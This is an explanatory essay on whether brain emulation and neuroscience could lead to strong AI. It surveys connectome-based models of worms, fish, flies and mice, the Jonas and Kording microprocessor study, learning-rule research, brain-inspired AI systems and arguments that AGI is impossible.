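Researchers could avoid searching for the right programs by copying a system that already has the abilities. Brain emulation would do this by reproducing a brain's internal workings in a computer. It is the one route to strong AI that brain science describes in principle, because researchers would need to know how each part of the brain responds to the parts connected to it, but would not need to understand intelligence. If they got those responses right, the copy should think as the original does.

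The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) compares this to playing an old Nintendo 64 game on a laptop. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's processor and memory, so the game runs as it did on the console, even if the emulator's programmer doesn't know how the game works. Neuroscientists have a harder task because they can't look up what each part of a brain does, as the programmer can for the chips that engineers designed.

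*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that only has to match a system's outputs. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. According to the report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a model must at least include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, distinguish types of cell and run at the timescale of spikes to count as an emulation. The list does not include the ability to learn, so a model could qualify without being able to form new memories.

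### From a living brain to a model

Researchers start with a living animal. They usually engineer its neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. They can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off while watching the others, because passive recording shows which neurons are active together but not which one drives which.

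Next they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the map gives the number of synapses between two cells but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the cells' electrical properties. Modellers write equations for the neurons and adjust these unknown values until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They then test the model on recordings not used in the fitting, or connect it to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

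| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, about ten times over | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80 per cent |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, in both sexes | Much of the brain, but rarely as single cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 per cent | About 1 million |
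| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001 per cent | Tiny samples, in patients |

The last column makes the recordings look better than they are. Calcium imaging of whole brains often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes. Sessions last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet recorded a whole brain in any species with every cell and spike visible, even if 90 per cent of the neurons counts as a whole brain.

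### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring map of its 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections and 2,000 connections to muscles. The project took 15 years. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the work, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map combines pieces of several worms. Later work found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

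Forty years on, nobody has a model that does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons send signals to its body without receiving any from its senses. It does not follow chemical trails or learn. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, the neurons control the body and also receive sensory feedback as it moves. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and moves a body with 96 muscles in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does.

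Five of BAAIWorm's neurons were checked against electrical recordings from real cells, and the others were filled in by grouping similar ones. A computer then searched for synapse properties that would make the network's activity match calcium recordings, so that match is partly built in. The zigzag is a better test, but it is only one behaviour, produced with fewer than half of the neurons.

Francesco Randi and colleagues found the most direct evidence that the worm's wiring diagram omits some of the signaling between neurons. In 2023 they used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the connections in the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals, such as neuropeptides, that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides,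 and as of 2025 no simulation of the worm included them.

Another approach doesn't use the wiring at all. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The team estimated that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. This approach would produce a simulation, not an emulation, and it doesn't model senses or movement.

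People who doubt that emulation will ever work often cite the worm. Schons, who led the work on the emulation report, answers in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into loops that no tracking software can follow, so the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. Computing power was never the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. This seems a good answer to the claim that the worm is too complicated to copy, but it is also a concession that the wiring diagram alone was not enough.

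### Larval zebrafish

A week-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film nearly its whole brain at once. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other images. They then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Almost no other dataset has both the activity and the wiring of one animal. This one has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading of the wiring map was still under way in early 2026.

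Models of the fish so far use either recordings of its brain activity or maps of its wiring, but not both. Alexander Immer and colleagues trained a neural network on the video alone to predict the next frames of brain activity. It did well over short spans and worse over longer ones, and training it first on two other fish did not help. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady and built a very simple model from the number of synapses between them. The model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, which they checked against recordings from 20 other fish. In this small circuit at least, the wiring explained much of the function.

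A third model, simZFish, reproduces one reflex, in which a fish swims to keep its place when the scene around it drifts. Each of its units represents a population of similar neurons. Its makers used the model to control a swimming robot, which held its position in moving water using only vision. This is good evidence that they understand the reflex, but they didn't need a map of the brain's synapses to build the model.

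### The fruit fly

The fly is the best example of learning function from wiring. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by adding almost nothing to the wiring. Each model neuron sums its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole brain. Whether the connection is positive or negative depends on the neurotransmitter that the cell probably uses.

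They fitted only that constant, setting it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Then they stimulated other taste neurons in the model, and the touch sensors in the antennae that trigger grooming, and compared the results with experiments in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated the same cells in real flies. The model was right on 91 per cent of 164 predictions.

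This result is striking for such crude simulated neurons, but the tests covered feeding and grooming, whose circuits are among the best understood in the fly. The model's neurons fire only when stimulated, so most of the virtual brain is inactive during a test. The model also leaves out hunger, learning and direct electrical connections between neurons.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system. They knew which of 64 cell types connect to which, but not how strong the connections are, so they trained the network to detect movement in film clips. The activity of its cells then resembled what other researchers had recorded in living flies. When the team scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the model did much worse. But the training worked only because the team already had a good idea of what the circuit is for. Nobody has such an idea for most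 of the human brain, and needing one removes some of the appeal of copying a brain without understanding it. Mineault adds that flies are born with very similar wiring, which determines much of what they do, while the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the chief executive of a start-up, Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and eating, next to a flickering image of its brain. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and the program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from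 the brain to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand.

The commands amount to "go forward", "turn" or "groom". The walking controllers came with the virtual body, already trained to imitate real flies, and Eon modified them only slightly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Activity in the visual system is prominent in the video but has little effect on what the fly does. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Eon's chief executive replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, as the essay points out, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. Shiu works with Eon, owns shares in it and co-wrote the emulation report. The company states that its fly does not prove that structure alone is enough.

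In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues at the University of Washington then demonstrated the problem by connecting the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walks very much like a fly. A worm's brain is not a model of a fly's, so realistic behaviour is not by itself evidence of a realistic brain.

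Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* accepted its main point but wanted more from the experiment. The team had not tried replacing the worm's connectome with a random or shuffled one, which would show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. One reviewer suspected that it did, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic, and thought that visual navigation would be harder to get from a worm's connectome. Another complaint was that Eon had published neither a paper nor code, so Brunton and Tuthill's team had to argue against a version they had designed themselves. These criticisms do not make behaviour a sufficient test. In September 2026, after a new connectome prompted many online videos of "fly brains" playing games, Mineault found that most of those he could check had no full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had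 learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

That connectome, of a male fly, has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's model had no nerve cord, and a separate map of the entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June, suggests that this matters. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, control of behaviour is spread over local circuits rather than concentrated in the brain.

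Mason McGill and colleagues at Janelia presented a more demanding model at a conference in November 2026. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report (许, 2026), describes how they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed patterns like those in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons in the model made it turn. The sphinx would be expected to fail this kind of comparison between activity inside the model and activity inside the animal. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped to build one of the connectomes used, called the approach very promising and was waiting to try the model once the team released it.

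### Mouse cortex and human-sized runs

There is no complete map of a mammal's brain to start from. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this way is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the cells. The researchers also recorded activity in the same tissue before slicing it. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which 104 have been fully proofread.

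The Allen Institute in Seattle has modelled 230,000 neurons in a column of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers worked out most of the connections from statistical rules about which types of cell tend to connect, then compared the model's responses to moving stripes with recordings from mice. The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005, had used the same strategy on rat cortex and published a detailed reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in 2015. Markram had talked of simulating a human brain within a decade. The European Union backed his larger Human Brain Project from 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its aims and management the following year, and it ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. One of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure and a warning that adding detail need not bring understanding. Blue Brain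 did fail to simulate a human brain, but its reconstruction showed that modellers can assemble a plausible piece of cortex from incomplete data.

Computers can now simulate about as many neurons as a human brain has. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. Most of the delay came from passing messages between chips. The team matched the model's overall activity to signals from a brain scanner, which average over enormous numbers of neurons.

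The wiring was largely guesswork. Schons explains that the team extrapolated it from a scan of one author's brain, far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the realistic number. The run therefore shows that computers can handle that many simulated neurons, but it is very weak evidence about whether the neurons were connected in a way that could think.

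### What stands between a map and an emulation

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, and proofreading alone has cost about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for around a billion dollars, the full cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

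The mouse target may be close. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Google has since released tracing software that reduces the human share of the proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would lower the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million. For a first human map, Schons simply multiplies the cost for a mouse by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion. The images of the human brain would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes.

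Researchers can take as long as they like to map a dead brain, but a living mammal's brain is too large and opaque for any known method to record the activity of all its cells. Modellers of mouse and human brains will therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Nobody can do this reliably yet, despite the successes in flies. Ordinary electron microscope images show few of the relevant molecules. A newer technique, which swells the tissue up to 20 times and stains particular proteins, could show more of them.

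Researchers also disagree about which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle this with experiments in worms, fish and flies. They would collect every kind of data from the same animals and test which kinds improve the model. This would also help with the estimates of running compute by identifying the coarsest description of a small brain that still works.

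### What this implies about complexity

A digital copy of a human brain would be very large compared with current software. Schons allows 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers for a fairly simple digital neuron. At 10,000 per neuron, a mouse brain would need 7×10^11, about as many as the largest AI models had in late 2025, and a human brain would need nearly 10^15. These figures are guesses about a kind of model that nobody has yet made to work, so they are not even a proven upper bound.

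Research on the worm shows that a complete wiring diagram is not a sufficient description of a nervous system. Randi's results show that neuropeptides and other details missing from the diagram affect which worm neuron responds to which, so anyone who wants to predict the activity of a particular worm will need them. The results don't show that intelligence must depend on these details, and it may be possible to build a machine that crawls towards food without them.

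The virtual flies show that a behaviour can be much easier to produce than the brain behind it is to copy. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control a fly's body, and it reproduced walking and flight, including fast turns, without a connectome. Brunton and Tuthill's sphinx walked with the wrong animal's connectome. Neither model is an accurate copy of a fly's brain. But walking is very different from the tasks that define strong AI, and these models cannot show that reasoning or learning would be equally easy to reproduce without copying a brain.

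## Why a model of neural activity is not yet a design for general intelligence

To build strong AI without copying a brain, engineers need a design that specifies what the machine must compute and how. A model can accurately reproduce the activity of neurons without specifying either. The usual explanation comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in work published in 1982 that an information-processing machine has to be understood at three levels.

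One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The computational level is what the machine works out and why. A cash register adds prices because, among other things, the total should not depend on the order of the goods, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level is the hardware, such as metal wheels or transistors. The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child with a pencil may use the same procedure as an electronic cash register. Someone with a perfect map of the register's circuits might never guess that it was for adding up prices.

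Most large models of neural activity describe hardware or fit data. In Fudan University's human-scale simulation, the model neurons had no task that required intelligence, and Immer's zebrafish network predicted brain activity without explaining what the brain was computing. simZFish explains more, but it covers only one reflex.

A design can leave part of the algorithmic level unspecified and let training determine it, as ResNet's did. Brain research could therefore help by identifying procedures the brain uses or the rule by which it learns them.

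### Looking for the procedure in a microprocessor

Many neuroscientists have hoped that enough data will make the brain's procedures clear. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this hope on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

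Others had raised the idea earlier. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio, and *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) extended the joke to brain research. But Jonas and Kording actually ran the analyses. They knew what a good answer would look like because computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on a circuit such as an adder, and stores the result.

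The analysis began by applying an algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes to the chip's wiring. The algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into groups, some of which held information between steps while others mostly reversed a signal. The groups reflected a mixture of local and chip-wide wiring patterns rather than different types of transistor, since the chip has only one physical type.

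Next they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. A further 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. The transistors needed for just one game belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake some of them for Donkey Kong transistors.

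Recording from single transistors was no more informative. A few switched on most often after the chip had drawn a pixel of a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond best to certain sights. But the transistors Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, while groups of 64 were strongly coordinated, a pattern also found in neural tissue. Average activity in patches of the chip had rhythms like brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the computation, and studying them would not help anyone work out how the chip runs a game.

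Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Finally, the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real parts of how the chip works, but neither shows that it follows a stored list of instructions.

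### Whether the chip was a fair test

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brains and chips misleading in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have backup circuits, which chips mostly lack. A chip can run any program without changing its hardware, while learning changes the brain's connections. Evolution has also made parts of the brain very specialised, so damage to one area can reveal more than damage to a general-purpose adder. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, was more sympathetic and thought the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

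Jonas and Kording concede that the chip differs from a brain, but point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small, it behaves the same way every time, and they could measure everything. They also admit that the games were poor experiments, because starting up a game uses many functions at once. They would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation.

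Sejnowski's objections seem right about lesions, but they do less to explain away the rhythms and the apparent preferences for brightness. The methods produced results that would look normal in a brain paper, even though the parts were not doing what those results suggested. Anyone who trusts the same results in brains needs an independent reason to do so.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using artificial neural networks, which might make a fairer test. They resemble brains more closely than a chip does, and researchers can still observe and alter every part. Some results are already discouraging for the popular method of looking for units that respond strongly to one kind of input. Several studies found that such units mattered less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and sometimes this selectivity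 went with worse performance.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, defend the study of single neurons. Suppose two neurons must represent two unrelated quantities. Firing rates cannot fall below zero and every spike uses energy, so the network often uses the least energy when each neuron represents one quantity. Each neuron's activity then reveals one of the quantities the network is tracking. They think a few such constraints explain much about the brain's algorithms, and that ion channels, dendrites and glia usually matter less. They also say that their case is far from proven, because testing it requires knowing what a brain area computes, and nobody knows this for vision.

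*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, February 2026) describes a test on simZFish, a simulated fish whose neural connections are known. The researchers recorded 36 simulated neural units while the fish watched moving patterns. A language model then wrote and improved hundreds of candidate programs to predict the activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods on the kinds of pattern used in training, but it did badly on a new kind, and its predictions implied the wrong connections. When the researchers also supplied a list of which connections existed, the search recovered whether each was excitatory or inhibitory and roughly how strong it was.

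Without information about what the fish was seeing, even the true circuit predicted the activity less accurately than a crude rule that used only average past activity. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore have ruled out the correct one. This is good evidence that wiring maps are useful, and it suggests that recordings alone may not reveal the brain's procedures. But the circuit had only 36 units and tidy equations, which makes it a very easy case.

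### The missing learning rule

If the brain's procedures are too hard to extract, a learning rule might be enough, since engineers could let a machine learn its own procedures. Any such rule has to solve the credit assignment problem. When someone misses a tennis ball, for example, the rule has to determine which of their 10^14 or more synapses to strengthen and which to weaken.

Artificial networks solve this with backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating the changes that gradient descent needs. Each connection strength, or weight, changes by

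Δw = −η × x × δ

where x is the activity of the sending unit, η is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and δ is the receiving unit's error signal. The error signal measures how much the network's total error would grow if that unit received slightly more input. A synapse could plausibly detect x, but δ is much harder to obtain. For a unit in the middle of the network,

δ = f′ × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

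where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the unit's outgoing connections, δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the error signals of the units at the other end, and f′ is how sensitive the unit's output is to its input. A computer starts at the output and works backwards. A neuron would somehow have to learn the strengths of the synapses that its own axon makes on other cells, along with those cells' errors, although its axon carries spikes the other way. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made this kind of objection in 1989, and Whittington and Dorrell still regard exact backpropagation as implausible in the brain.

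The brain could instead broadcast one signal to all its synapses, meaning roughly "that went well". This works in small networks, but in large ones each synapse contributes so little to the outcome that it takes a huge number of attempts to tell whether changing it helped.

Theorists have therefore looked for ways to give each neuron its own error signal. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the backward connections do not need to copy the forward ones. If fixed random connections carry the errors back, the forward weights gradually adjust until the errors become useful. The method did well on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, but Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that it performed far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation's performance on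 ImageNet by letting the backward connections learn too. So the need to know the outgoing weights may not rule out something like backpropagation in the brain, though there are other obstacles.

Another family of proposals relies on the shape of pyramidal cells. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, while feedback from other areas arrives at the far end of a long dendrite, so a cell might keep its ordinary input separate from its error signal. In predictive coding, some neurons represent the difference between predicted and actual activity. Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation using only information available at each synapse. In a scheme that Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues published in 2024, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the synapses then change to make that activity more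 likely next time. This scheme learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples.

The best experimental evidence for individual error signals comes from Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT, who first reported it in 2023. Mice had to turn a striped image on a screen by raising the activity of four or five chosen neurons and lowering that of four or five others nearby. The team recorded activity in both the cell bodies and the distant dendrites, and the difference between the two carried information about reward and error. The sign of that difference depended on whether the neuron was supposed to become more or less active, which would not happen with a single broadcast signal. However, the chosen neurons controlled the image directly, which makes them more like the output of an artificial network than its middle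 layers. The experiment did not trace how errors get back through many stages, which is the hard part of the problem.

Other findings don't look much like backpropagation. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found in 2017 that in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, one long burst of voltage can strengthen synapses active seconds before or after it. This lets a cell learn to respond to a place almost immediately. William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues reported in 2025 that synapses on different branches of the same cell follow different rules as a mouse learns a movement. Some strengthen when neighbouring synapses are active at the same time, and others when the cell fires.

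The brain may have several learning rules, and nobody has shown how they work together. Engineers can still build AI with backpropagation, but they cannot take a recipe for human learning from neuroscience, even if the rules turn out to be short.

### Machines built from theories of the brain

Some researchers have filled the gaps with theory and built a working model. In 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million spiking neurons. It receives images of digits and symbols through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, and completing simple patterns like those in intelligence tests. Like people, it recalls items at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle.

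Spaun was an unusually complete model because it linked a task to a procedure and the procedure to neurons. But Eliasmith's team supplied the procedures by deciding what each part should compute, and then calculated the connections that would make spiking neurons do it. Spaun learns from reward in one of its eight tasks, but it could not pick up a new one as a person would. Although it is good evidence that spiking neurons can carry out such procedures, it provides little evidence about how the brain acquires them.

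Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex operates and build machines on the same principles. An early version of his theory focused on learning sequences. In a 2016 test of predicting taxi demand in New York, Numenta's system was about as accurate as a standard artificial neural network and adapted quickly when the pattern changed. In his later theory, each of the cortex's many small columns learns its own models of whole objects, and the columns vote on what they are sensing.

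The later theory led to Monty, a program that recognises objects by moving a sensor over them. In tests its developers published in 2025, it learned 77 simulated household objects from little data and could add new ones without forgetting the old, both advantages over many ordinary networks. But after 20 years, the results are still about recognising objects and predicting sequences. Nobody has shown that the same module can also do algebra or follow an argument, which the theory requires.

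In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) describes the brain's algorithms as a "middle level" about which neuroscience knows very little. He proposes to guess them from a few basic facts, such as that groups of neurons represent information together. His central algorithm stores and completes patterns, and takes about 50 lines of code. He treats this brevity as a strong sign that the brain uses something similar. That doesn't follow, because it is easy to write short programs that have nothing to do with the brain. He presents even a minimal AGI as a goal for future research.

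The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had a much more impressive headline result. With only 27 million adjustable numbers, it scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Far larger language models had scored lower. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released the model in June 2025. It has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation, a design inspired by the different timescales at which brain areas work.

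ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, then measured 32 per cent on puzzles it keeps hidden and examined which parts of the model produced the performance. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size changed the score by only about five percentage points. The score depended much more on the model repeatedly feeding its answer back in and improving it. It also depended heavily on training with altered versions of the worked examples from the test puzzles. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung dropped the biological justification and the two modules, kept the repeated improvement, and reached about 45 per cent with a single network a quarter of the size.

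Direct comparisons like ARC Prize's are the tests most needed for brain-inspired systems, but they are rare. A brain-inspired system can work for reasons unrelated to what it borrows from the brain. Spaun and Monty have not been compared as directly on a broad set of reasoning tasks.

### What neuroscience did contribute

Brain research has contributed to the design of some artificial networks. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the cat's visual cortex. What they called simple cells respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, while complex cells respond to a similar edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on these findings in 1980. In a convolutional network, one set of units detects the same small pattern all over the image, and the next set responds if the pattern appeared anywhere in a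 neighbourhood. Lindsay traces both kinds of layer to Hubel and Wiesel's cells.

Convolutional networks took a simple procedure from research on the cat's cortex. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such networks with backpropagation from 1989, and the networks that won image-recognition contests after 2012 also depended on large collections of labelled photographs and fast graphics chips. None of these came from research on the cat. A convolutional network also makes distant units share exactly the same weights, and the cat's cortex has no known way to do this with its cells.

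The link between dopamine and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is just as well known, but here the mathematics came first. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who drew on psychologists' studies of conditioning in animals, developed a method in the 1980s that learns from errors in its own predictions:

error = reward now + γ × value expected next − value expected before

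where γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice. The neurons fired at unexpected juice. Once a light reliably came first, they fired at the light instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that the error in the formula behaves in the same way.

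Some neuroscientists now argue that dopamine instead helps animals work backwards from a reward to its cause. Either way, the original match gave neuroscience a theory of what certain cells compute. AI researchers already had the algorithm, but the match gave them some reassurance that they were on a sensible path.

### Whether AI still needs the brain

In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and 26 colleagues argued for much closer cooperation between neuroscience and AI research. The group included Sejnowski, Kording, Hawkins and LeCun, some of whom had disagreed about the microprocessor. They pointed out that animals handle a changing physical world far more easily than machines do, and that those abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years before language appeared. They proposed an "embodied Turing test",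 in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

The US government's brain research programme, the NIH BRAIN Initiative, has adopted a similar aim. Its *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap* (2025) calls for computer models that explain how biological mechanisms produce thought and behaviour, and puts biological plausibility ahead of performance. It notes that the brain uses less power than current AI systems. The programme has invested more than $3.5 billion since 2014, but the roadmap says nobody yet knows which features of the brain are essential to this efficiency and which are incidental. An engineer who wanted to borrow from the brain would need to know this.

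Among the sceptics, the Harvard cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman reviewed the standard examples of brain research helping AI in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that detailed ideas usually travelled from AI to neuroscience. Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that build in people's ideas about how minds work. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation and spent decades looking for its counterpart in the brain, said in 2023 that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

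The sceptics have the stronger argument about the recent past, but their case is weaker as a prediction. Neuroscience could still supply something valuable, most plausibly a way to learn continually from little data or to run on less power. However, strong AI does not need to match the brain's efficiency, and if it matched people at cognitive tasks, it would not need to pass the beaver test. The roadmap's description of current AI as good at narrow tasks also fit the language models of 2025 poorly, and it has become less accurate since.

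### The argument that nobody can model the brain

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing from how little anyone can model that AGI is mathematically impossible. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, sets out their reasoning step by step in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

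In outline, it runs as follows:

- The human brain is a complex system.
- Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do.
- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software, which requires such a model.
- Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on much more than its last few steps and it cannot be averaged over time without losing information. A sample of such a system's past is a poor guide to its future, so they argue that machine learning fails for lack of representative data. They apply the same argument to language, and think it is impossible even to begin collecting the data a network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation.

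Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is complex in this sense, but objects that an impossibility claim needs a proof, like Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that existing mathematics falls short. They rely partly on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics could do better.

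His more important reply is that AGI has to do what the brain does only well enough to fall within the range of human ability, and can do it by other means. It doesn't have to emulate the brain or predict what any particular brain will do. Landgrebe and Smith ask for exact prediction and mathematically guaranteed reliability, but people drive cars and hold conversations without either. Rapaport adds that a mind has to leave things out of its picture of the world to be able to act.

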